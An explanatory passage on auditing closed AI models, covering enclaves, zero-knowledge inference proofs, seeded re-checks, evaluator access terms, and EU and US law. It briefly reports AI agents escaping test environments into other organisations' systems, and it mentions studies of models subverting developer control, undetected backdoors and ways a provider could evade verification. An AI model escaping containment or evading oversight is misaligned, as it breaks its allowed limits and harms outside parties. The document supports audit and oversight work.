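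Both sides have to trust the chip manufacturer, whose lowest-level software is closed, and assume that it won't collude with the cloud company. They also have to trust the software inside the enclave, because an enclave will run even a program that copies the questions to an outside server. Reading all the code first would guard against this, but the code that runs a closed model is a trade secret. One solution is to let each side hide parts of its code, provided that the hidden parts use only functions from an approved list, none of which can send data out.

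#### Two trials

*Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* (Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues) describes a 2024 trial by Anthropic, the UK institute and OpenMined, a non-profit that develops privacy software. The trial exposed no real secrets to risk, because GPT-2, an old open-weight model, stood in for Anthropic's models and the test data was five rows from a public biology dataset. Agreeing on the computation and running it took 28 minutes, even with everyone on the same call. Only 71 seconds of that were spent moving the data and computing.

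Google DeepMind announced a trial with real secrets in August 2026. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) presents it as the first for a proprietary, frontier-class model. AVERI, an institute that works on AI auditing, tested Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite with unreleased safety prompts from the benchmark consortium MLCommons. Singapore's AI Safety Institute used its own prompts about harmful content. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, Google could see neither the prompts nor the responses.

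That secrecy still depended partly on Google. Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, explain that AVERI accepted some code it couldn't inspect because rebuilding the model's software from open-source parts would have taken too much engineering. Google's services also signed and verified the attestation report. AVERI wanted to hide its questions from Google, but Google owned the model, ran the cloud and helped verify the enclave. Trask and colleagues acknowledge these gaps and plan to revisit them.

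AVERI received only the model's answers, so its test was a black-box test with secret questions. If the provider agreed, an enclave could also run code that reads log-probabilities or activations. In a test of how wording affects answers, the enclave would keep the weights fixed and let the auditor control the random draws. But the auditor would be testing the model without its usual router, filters and hidden prompts, unless the provider loaded those too.

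Trask and colleagues cite a 2023 NVIDIA estimate that secure enclaves add less than 5% computing overhead on the type of chip they used. They consider legal agreements and code review the main bottleneck. Larger models need clusters of enclaves, where the timing of messages between chips might leak details of the model's design. NIST, the American standards agency, is working with OpenMined on secure evaluations.

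#### Linking an audit to later answers

*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) proposes using enclaves after the audit as well. The enclave publishes a signed record that links the hash of the model, the hash of the test and the result. When a customer later sends a question to a model in an enclave, the answer comes with a signature showing that the audited model produced it, so the customer could tell whether the audit result applies.

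Schnabl and colleagues built a prototype that ran Llama-3.1-8B, compressed to 4 bits per weight, in Amazon enclaves with CPUs but no GPUs. They tested it on 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks. Processing 100,000 tokens cost $5.80 in the enclave, $2.61 on similar CPUs without an enclave, and $0.12 on a GPU. The enclave roughly doubled the cost, and most of the 48-fold difference from the GPU came from the slower hardware. Accuracy on MMLU was 51.4% in the enclave and 58.9% for the uncompressed model on the GPU.

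At those speeds, a study of 5,000 calls with 1,000 tokens each would take about a month in the enclave and seven hours on the graphics chip. Enclaves on graphics chips should be much faster, though Schnabl and colleagues expected them to take around five times as long as ordinary processing. NVIDIA's figure is a 5% slowdown.

### Proving which model gave an answer

A provider can also prove that a particular model produced an answer, without revealing the model, by using a cryptographic method called a zero-knowledge proof. These proofs don't depend on trusting a chip manufacturer. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) surveys them.

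The provider publishes a commitment to the weights, a short code that ties it to those weights without revealing them. It then runs the model on the customer's prompt and records every intermediate value. From this record it computes a proof that the committed weights produce the answer from the prompt. Anyone with the commitment, the prompt, the answer and the proof can verify the proof, usually within seconds.

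Most of the work in a language model consists of multiplying weights by inputs and adding the results. Suppose the weights are 3 and 5 and the inputs are 2 and 4, so the output is $3\times2 + 5\times4 = 26$. The provider draws a line through the weights, $w(x) = 3 + 2x$, which equals 3 at $x=0$ and 5 at $x=1$. It does the same for the inputs with $a(x) = 2 + 2x$, and sends the checker their product:

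$$p(x) = w(x)\,a(x) = 6 + 10x + 4x^2.$$

The checker confirms that $p(0) + p(1) = 26$, then picks a random number, say 10, and calculates $p(10) = 506$. The provider must then reveal $w(10) = 23$ and $a(10) = 22$, whose product is also 506. The commitment prevents the provider from lying about $w(10)$.

If the provider had used a cheaper model with weights of 3 and 4, the output would have been 22. The provider would then need a different polynomial whose values at 0 and 1 add up to 22. Two different quadratics agree at two points at most, so checking them at a random number from a very large range would almost certainly expose the substitution.

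This method, called sumcheck, takes 12 rounds for 4,096 products, with each round halving the number of terms. Real systems also disguise the revealed values, because numbers like 23 would gradually expose the weights. For operations that aren't simple sums, the provider proves that each input-output pair appears in a table fixed in advance.

#### What the proofs cost

Proofs are quick to check but slow to produce. For a model with 13 billion parameters, zkLLM needs 803 seconds to prove one pass over 2,048 tokens, or about 0.39 seconds per token. The proof is smaller than 200 kilobytes. *NanoZK* (2026) describes proving each layer separately, so that many machines can share the work and finish sooner.

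The highest speed in Xia and colleagues' survey comes from a vendor, Attestable, which reports 53 tokens per second for the 31-billion-parameter Gemma 4 on one chip. That is about 20 times zkLLM's speed, on a much larger model, but Xia and colleagues warn against comparing the systems directly because they differ in hardware, security level and input length.

An auditor can request proofs for a random sample of answers instead of for every answer. If the provider commits to all its answers first and the auditor then picks 44 at random to check, the auditor has a 99% chance of catching a provider that substituted another model in 10% of them.

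Most proof systems work with whole numbers, so they prove the output of a rounded version of the model. Song (2026), in *FlashProve-Next*, points out that this version can choose a different token from the real one when two candidates are nearly tied. An honest provider then can't prove its own answer. Song's system instead checks the provider's actual floating-point calculations, allowing for rounding errors within published limits. The provider also commits to the hidden prompts and the sampling rule, so it can't change the system prompt unnoticed.

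To save time, Song's system proves only a random sample of the calculations. If a share $\sigma$ of the work is bad, the chance that $k$ samples all miss it is

$$(1-\sigma)^k.$$

With $\sigma = 0.5$ and 105 samples, this probability is $2^{-105}$. Even a provider that made $2^{64}$ attempts would have less than one chance in a trillion of going undetected. But at this default setting, a provider could cheat on just under half of the work and still pass. Lowering the limit to 10% requires 691 samples and about 6.6 times as much computation for the proof.

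Song tested the system on open-weight Qwen models. In a mode that needs less computation but gives a weaker guarantee, generating a proof for a model with 0.6 billion parameters took 450 seconds on a graphics chip, and checking it took about 10 milliseconds. The system doesn't cover separate safety classifiers or summaries of reasoning, so an auditor would still have to test for their effects.

#### Cheaper checks

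Committing to a record of a calculation is much faster than proving the whole calculation. *TensorCommitments* (2026) reports a method that adds about 1% to the time of a 10-second run of LLaMA2-13B. In *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026), the provider commits to the activations and then reveals a randomly chosen part of them. For Llama-2-7B, committing took 5.8 milliseconds, while zkLLM needed 388 seconds to prove the whole calculation. But each proof includes some of the weights, so the method is a poor fit for a provider that wants to keep them secret.

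A checker who has the weights can simply repeat the calculation. Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025), in *DiFR*, allow for the small numerical errors that make exact repetition unreliable. The provider and the checker use the same seed, which gives every candidate token $i$ the same random number $g_i$. Both add it, multiplied by the temperature $T$, to the token's logit $z_i$, and choose the token with the highest total. If the provider returns token $c$ and the checker gets token $v$, the score is

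$$\delta = (z_v + T g_v) - (z_c + T g_c).$$

Suppose at a temperature of 1 the checker's totals are 14.4 for "password" and 14.2 for "firewall". If the provider returned "firewall", the score is the difference, 0.2. Rounding errors rarely produce such a gap, but a different model or changed setting often does, so the checker averages the scores over many tokens.

In tests on open-weight models, more than 98% of the tokens matched exactly when the provider was honest. The method distinguished a model compressed to 4 bits from the original almost perfectly within 300 tokens. It adds no overhead for the provider, and the checker can process a finished answer faster than the provider generated it.

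For a closed model, the checker would also need the hidden prompts and reasoning. Providers could use the method to find their own faults, such as the 2025 bug that sometimes dropped the most likely token from Claude's choices. For outsiders to use it, a trusted body would need to hold a copy of the model, perhaps in an enclave.

Some systems re-run an answer only if someone disputes it. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) notes that a result in such a system isn't final until the dispute period ends. Song adds that at least one honest party must have its own copy of the model, which is usually not the case for a closed model.

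| Method | What an outsider must trust | Cost | Main weakness for a closed model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full zero-knowledge proof | The cryptography | 803 seconds for 2,048 tokens with 13 billion parameters (zkLLM) | Usually proves a rounded version of the model |
| Hardware attestation | The chip manufacturer, the software and whoever verifies the report | Under 5% on an NVIDIA H100, by NVIDIA's estimate | Secret code and flaws in the hardware |
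| Re-running with a shared seed | Whoever re-runs the model | One extra pass over the text | The checker needs the weights and all hidden text |

All three methods establish which model ran, but not whether it is reliable. A committed model can give the same wrong answer every time and still produce valid proofs. It can also contain a backdoor, because the commitment fixes the weights without showing what is in them. In a test of wording, if the answers to both versions come with proofs for the same model and hidden prompt, the auditor can rule out a substituted model or an edited prompt as the cause of a difference. The difference could still come from the wording, chance, or anything the proof doesn't cover.

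### Open-weight models as stand-ins

Anyone can study an open-weight model to find an explanation for its behavior, then use a closed model's API to test whether the explanation's predictions hold there too. This requires no permission from the closed model's provider.

Suppose an auditor finds that the word "attacker" makes an open model give shorter advice about servers by activating a signal associated with malicious requests. The auditor can find ten other words that activate the same signal and ten that don't, put each into the question, and send each version to the closed model many times. If eight of the first ten words shorten the advice but only two of the others do, Fisher's exact test gives p = 0.02. This is good evidence that the prediction from the open model also holds for the closed one. The closed model may still work differently inside, since a separate filter trained on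 similar examples could react to the same words.

The auditor should choose the words before testing the closed model and, if possible, start with several open models. A pattern that appears in models from different developers is more likely to hold in another. If the prediction fails, the explanation may still be right for the open models, but the auditor has no grounds for applying it to the closed one.

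Auditors can use an open-weight model as a stand-in for a closed one, but it may not reveal every cause of the closed model's behavior. Thinking Machines Lab's experiment on an open-weight Qwen model traced run-to-run variation to changes in the order of additions, which probably affect closed models too. Karvonen and colleagues describe another possible cause in mixture-of-experts models. If each component network can take only a limited number of tokens at once, other customers' requests can affect which components process the auditor's text. Outsiders usually don't know whether a closed model works this way, so the explanation from Qwen may be correct but incomplete.

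## Who gets access, on what terms, and what the law requires

An auditor needs only an ordinary API account to check whether a finding from an open-weight model holds for a closed one. The provider sets the terms of that account and can close it. An auditor who needs more access, such as to raw reasoning or an unreleased model, must have the provider's agreement or legal backing.

### Testing without an agreement

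Some useful tests may break a provider's terms of service. OpenAI's terms for ChatGPT rule out large scripted tests of the product. Bans on reverse engineering, common in software terms, could cover attempts to measure a model's width. Carlini and colleagues had OpenAI's permission to do this. To a provider, an auditor searching for prompts that defeat safety training looks much like someone planning to misuse the model.

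*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) argues that such terms discourage honest research. Researchers risk losing their accounts and, in the United States, may also fear a lawsuit under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking. Some companies run access programmes for researchers, but Longpre and colleagues consider these a poor substitute for independent testing, partly because the company chooses who takes part.

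A ban can also weaken an audit's statistical results. If an auditor plans 300 questions and the provider closes the account after 120 answers with no failures, the upper bound on the failure rate is about 2.5%, instead of the 1% that 300 such answers would have given. If the auditor had left the riskiest questions until last, the 120 answers would also provide little evidence about them. Asking the questions in random order reduces this second problem.

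Cost is a smaller obstacle, at least for short questions. At a hypothetical price of $10 per million tokens, a study of 5,000 calls with 1,500 tokens each costs $75. At the same length per call, the 29,956 failure-free answers needed to bound the failure rate at 1 in 10,000 would cost about $450. Testing agents is far more expensive. If each run of a task uses 200,000 tokens, running 165 tasks ten times each costs $3,300 for one model and nearly $50,000 for 15.

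Longpre and colleagues propose two protections. Under a legal safe harbour, the provider promises not to sue people who test in good faith and follow its rules for reporting flaws. Under a technical safe harbour, it also promises not to suspend their accounts for it. The second promise is harder to keep because the provider has to decide during the test whether it is dealing with a researcher or an attacker, whereas a court can judge good faith afterwards. Longpre and colleagues suggest that an independent body, such as a university, could vet researchers in advance, so that companies don't choose who tests their models. A fair appeals process would help people whose accounts a provider bans by mistake.

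*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) also proposes ways to handle flaws after testers find them, including a standard reporting form and reporting programmes that cover more than security bugs. Because a flaw in one model often exists in others, the paper proposes a centre that would pass reports to every affected company.

Several providers have since accepted a version of these protections through the EU's voluntary 2025 Code of Practice for general-purpose AI. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it that year, while Meta declined. Companies that sign its safety chapter agree not to retaliate, legally or technically, against independent external evaluators for their tests or published findings. In return, evaluators must not deliberately disrupt the service, misuse users' data, endanger public safety or use their findings as a threat. They must also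 follow the company's disclosure procedure, which can delay publication by more than 30 business days only in exceptional cases. The chapter concerns systemic risks, such as help with biological weapons or large cyberattacks, so it is unclear whether it would protect someone who uses an ordinary account to test whether rewording a question makes a model's advice about a web server worse.

### Evaluators inside the companies

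In September 2026, Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei and OpenAI CEO Sam Altman said they would welcome outside evaluators with employee-level access, according to The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic open their doors, watchdogs want full access* (2026). People in the field call them embedded evaluators. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes them as the first step in a wider call by company leaders to pace the development of the most capable models.

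Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and pioneer of neural networks, was among more than 100 people who signed a letter on 18 September setting terms for such arrangements. The text, AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), has five conditions:

1. Evaluators keep full editorial control and disclose conflicts of interest. AI companies don't own or govern them, do other significant business with them, or make payment depend on their findings.
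2. Each company hosts several organisations with different expertise, and lets them explain publicly where they disagree with each other or with its staff.
3. Evaluators disclose their methods, findings and level of access, and can speak to the company's board directly. The company can ask for redactions only for a limited time and only to protect intellectual property, customers' information, privacy, security or public safety.
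4. Evaluators have protection against retaliatory lawsuits, and funding they can count on even after an unflattering report.
5. Evaluators get the same access as highly privileged employees who do similar work, including private conversations with staff. Data belonging to customers and other third parties is an exception.

The forum is an interested party, because its members include METR and AVERI, which evaluate AI models or work on auditing them. But many signatories are academics, including Stephen Casper, who led the 2024 paper on the limits of black-box audits.

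The letter does not forbid a company to pay its evaluator. Stan (2026) reports in *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* that in September Anthropic named Faculty, the AI arm of the consulting firm Accenture, as its first embedded evaluator. According to a headline linked from that article, Anthropic is paying the firm and acknowledged in its announcement that this is not how it should work.

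### Disputes over publication

Anthropic and OpenAI privately sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, according to two unnamed people cited in Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026). Amodei, Anthropic's CEO, had said that evaluators should be able to publish their main findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI had promised them "editorial independence".

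Their reason was that an evaluator working inside one company could take trade secrets to a rival. The negotiators discussed having employees watch the evaluators, and barring anyone embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. According to Stan, both companies wanted strict control until at least 5 October, but by 8 October Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have moved on.

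Both companies disputed part of this account. Anthropic told Reuters that evaluators it has already worked with choose their own methods and decide what to publish. It keeps the right to review and approve reports from new firms while they learn how its models work. OpenAI denied wanting to approve whole reports. It said it usually removes confidential details, and evaluators can say when it has made large cuts.

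The companies' concern is reasonable, since even a few log-probabilities can reveal something about a model's design. But another person told Reuters that information companies consider crucial intellectual property can overlap with what an evaluator needs to judge a risk. For example, an evaluator might find that a closed model gives dangerous server advice mainly when a router sends the request to a smaller network. The router's rules would help explain the failure, but they may also be a trade secret. If the company removes them from the report, readers learn that the failure exists but not which customers it affects.

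#### OpenAI's first agreements

The clearest published terms come from a pilot that OpenAI announced on 16 November in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. It involves four organisations:

- Apollo Research is sending six people for four months. They will investigate whether models try to subvert their developers' control, and whether the models' reasoning would reveal it.
- METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far. It can sample the model at different points in its training and set its own priorities within the agreed access. OpenAI also intends to have it test the company's monitoring.
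- Transluce will spend six weeks on site reviewing how well OpenAI's own alignment tests detect behaviour such as deception, as described in Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.
- Goodfire will study the internals of models, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers improve them.

This access is much more than an API customer gets. For example, an evaluator who can sample earlier versions of a model could find out when in training it began to give shorter security advice if the prompt contained a word such as "attacker".

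Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the pilot and the choice of evaluators but concludes that the pilot falls short of Altman's pledge. OpenAI says it is offering "some of the same internal resources" that its researchers use, depending on the evaluation. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) also describes the programme as much more restrictive than the access Altman promised. Mowshowitz also questions Goodfire's role, which looks to him like contract work. He cites a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down.

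OpenAI can ask Apollo Research to remove confidential information from what it publishes, including evidence for Apollo Research's conclusions, but cannot ask for a cut merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo Research can explain how the cuts affect its conclusions. Under a stricter rule for conversations with staff, Apollo Research can publish what an employee tells it about a problem only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo Research can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo Research can say so and explain how this limits its findings.

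Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) treats the right to explain such limits publicly as an essential part of the agreement. These explanations let readers distinguish "we found no problem" from "we could not check", but readers still can't tell whether the company withheld something harmless or something serious.

### Whether the evaluators are independent

An evaluator with good access may still produce weak evidence. For example, an evaluator with employee-level access who asks each question once learns less about run-to-run variation than a customer who asks each one 20 times. Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) discusses how to make the results of the new access useful.

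The evaluator's interests matter too. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, objects that the forum's 12 member organisations have close ties to the AI industry through donors and through staff who move between the two. He gives the example of one member, Guidelight, whose chief executive used to be a policy and ethics adviser at OpenAI.

The letter cites AEF-1, the forum's December 2025 standard, as an example of suitable terms. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, argues that AEF-1's conflict-of-interest rules have large gaps. He finds that its employment check misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers. The standard requires evaluators to disclose ownership by a competitor but does not expressly forbid competitors from controlling them. In his hypothetical example, a company offers its evaluator a job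 at four times the salary during the evaluation.

Some overlap is hard to avoid, because many of the people able to test the most capable models learned how at the companies that make them. A waiting period between jobs would deal with the job offer in Bak-Coleman's example. But he also objects that an evaluator who hopes to be invited back has a reason to be gentle, and neither a waiting period nor disclosure would remove that reason. It would be weaker if a body other than the company chose the evaluator.

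### What different audits let an auditor assert

Readers of an audit need to know how much of it depends on the company's word. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels, which describe how much confidence an audit supports, unlike the access levels AL1 to AL3, which describe what the auditor can use. The last column of this table applies the assurance levels to the earlier help desk example, where the claim is that at most 1% of answers contain dangerous advice. The wording in that column is only illustrative.

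| Level | Basis of the audit | What the auditor could assert |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | A time-limited audit of one system that relies heavily on information from the company | The system met the 1% bound during the test, if the company described it correctly |
| AAL-2 | More non-public information, less reliance on the company's statements, and a wider look at the company | The system met the bound, and the company's records support its account of how it runs and updates the system |
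| AAL-3 | Fewer assumptions and a fuller range of systems and processes | The same, with little left to take on trust |
| AAL-4 | Continuous checks designed to withstand deception | The bound still holds, and the company is not deceiving the auditor in any way that matters |

Brundage and colleagues consider AAL-1 the best current practice and recommend it for all frontier model developers. They want the leading companies to reach AAL-2 soon. AAL-3 and AAL-4 are not yet technically or organisationally feasible. Ruling out deception would require, among other things, proof that the model being tested is the one customers use. Cryptographic methods could provide this proof, but they are still slow.

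They also want an audit's conclusions to lapse when the assumptions behind them stop being true. An audit would list those assumptions, such as an unchanged system prompt, and automated monitoring of the API would look for changes. This would help with drift, though only the company could confirm that the prompt was the same.

Several of the paper's co-authors work for organisations that sell or carry out evaluations, including METR, Apollo Research, the AI Underwriting Company and UL Solutions. They would gain from wider auditing. That is a reason to examine their recommendations on how much auditing a company should buy, though it doesn't make the levels less useful for describing an audit.

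### What EU law requires

An agreement lasts only as long as both sides want it, but the EU's AI Act gives the European Commission powers that don't depend on the provider's consent. The Commission has been able to use these powers against providers of general-purpose models since 2 August 2026.

Under Article 91, the Commission can request the technical documents that the Act obliges a provider to keep, and any other information it needs to check compliance. If that information isn't enough, Article 92 allows the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, to evaluate the model itself. The Office can also evaluate a model to investigate systemic risks, for example after a warning from its panel of independent scientists. The Commission can appoint outside experts to do the evaluation and request access through an API or other suitable technical means, including source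 code. Article 92 doesn't mention weights or activations, though "technical means" may be broad enough to include them.

A provider that refuses access or supplies misleading information risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Under Article 93, the Commission can also require a provider to reduce a risk, or to restrict or withdraw the model.

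These powers belong to the Commission and the experts it appoints, so they give a university, newspaper or business customer no right of access. The Code of Practice, which companies can use to show that they comply with the Act, is more relevant to other auditors. Its signatories agree to have qualified, independent external evaluators test a model for systemic risks. They can skip this if the model is at least as safe as one they have already assessed, or if they searched early and found nobody suitable.

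Signatories also agree that, after release, they will give an adequate number of external evaluators free access to the most capable version on the market, its reasoning, and a version with the fewest safety measures. This access resembles AL1. They also agree not to train on the evaluators' questions without permission, which partly addresses the worry that testing a closed model gives away a secret benchmark.

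#### The planned investigations

According to Reuters, Bloomberg reported on 4 December 2026 that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as that month. Both companies had disclosed that AI agents had escaped test environments and entered other organisations' systems. In October, The Next Web relayed a report that the Commission was asking both companies how they contain and test their models.

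It is uncertain whether the Act covers these incidents. It exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and The Next Web reported that some lawyers think this exemption covers the companies' tests. But the exemption does not apply to testing in real-world conditions. The Commission could argue that a test met that description once an agent reached a real system, and the companies could reply that they never intended to test in the real world.

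### What US law requires

American rules mostly require companies to disclose what they do. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026, applies most of its duties to developers of very large models with annual revenue above $500 million. These developers must publish a framework describing how they handle catastrophic risks, including how they use third parties to assess them. When they release a new frontier model, they must summarise their risk assessments and say how much outside evaluators took part. Each violation carries a penalty of up to $1 million.

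A company that used no outside evaluators could therefore comply by disclosing that fact. The law gives outsiders no right to test a model. It also focuses on catastrophic risk, which would rarely include a model answering badly when a customer rewords a question. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025 and due to take effect in January 2027, takes a similar approach.

President Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and NVIDIA signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes its four layers of oversight. The company monitors its models during training and use, an internal team checks that the monitoring works, an independent external auditor or evaluator assesses the same controls, and a committee of independent directors oversees all of this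 and receives the auditors' reports.

The accord creates no legal requirements. Trump called it morally binding and told reporters that AI companies should police themselves. Its external layer has a narrower task than an audit of the model, since an auditor could find that a company's controls work as designed without querying the model.

The accord also does not define who counts as independent or how auditors should handle conflicts of interest, as Desai (2026) points out in *Schellman CEO*. Desai runs Schellman, which sells accredited AI assurance, so the accreditation she favours "where appropriate" would benefit firms like hers. Her criticism is still sound, because two companies could meet the same commitment with audits of very different quality.

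### Repeated runs and varied inputs

The forum's letter does not cover how often evaluators should repeat a test or whether they should vary the wording, which is understandable because it is meant to let them choose their own methods. The accord's four layers, as Mascellino describes them, don't specify a method either, and California's law leaves the choice to the developer.

Brundage and colleagues include harm from a model's "unreliable performance profile" among the risks an audit should cover, and they want procedures to be reproducible where possible. Their summary of the framework doesn't specify how many runs or rewordings to use. Desai mentions a new certification for AI agents that includes retesting every quarter. Retests can reveal drift, but a single run each quarter wouldn't distinguish drift from chance variation.

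The Code of Practice is the most explicit. It requires evaluations to be scientifically sound, and its glossary lists ways to demonstrate this, such as using large enough samples, reporting measures of statistical significance, and running an evaluation several times under different conditions, for instance with stronger or weaker prompts. A company can choose other ways, and all of this applies only to evaluations of systemic risks.

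The choice of method can determine an audit's result. In the earlier server example, the model succeeded 85% of the time on one version and 60% on the other. An auditor who asked each version once would see no mistakes about half the time, and could truthfully report that the model had passed.
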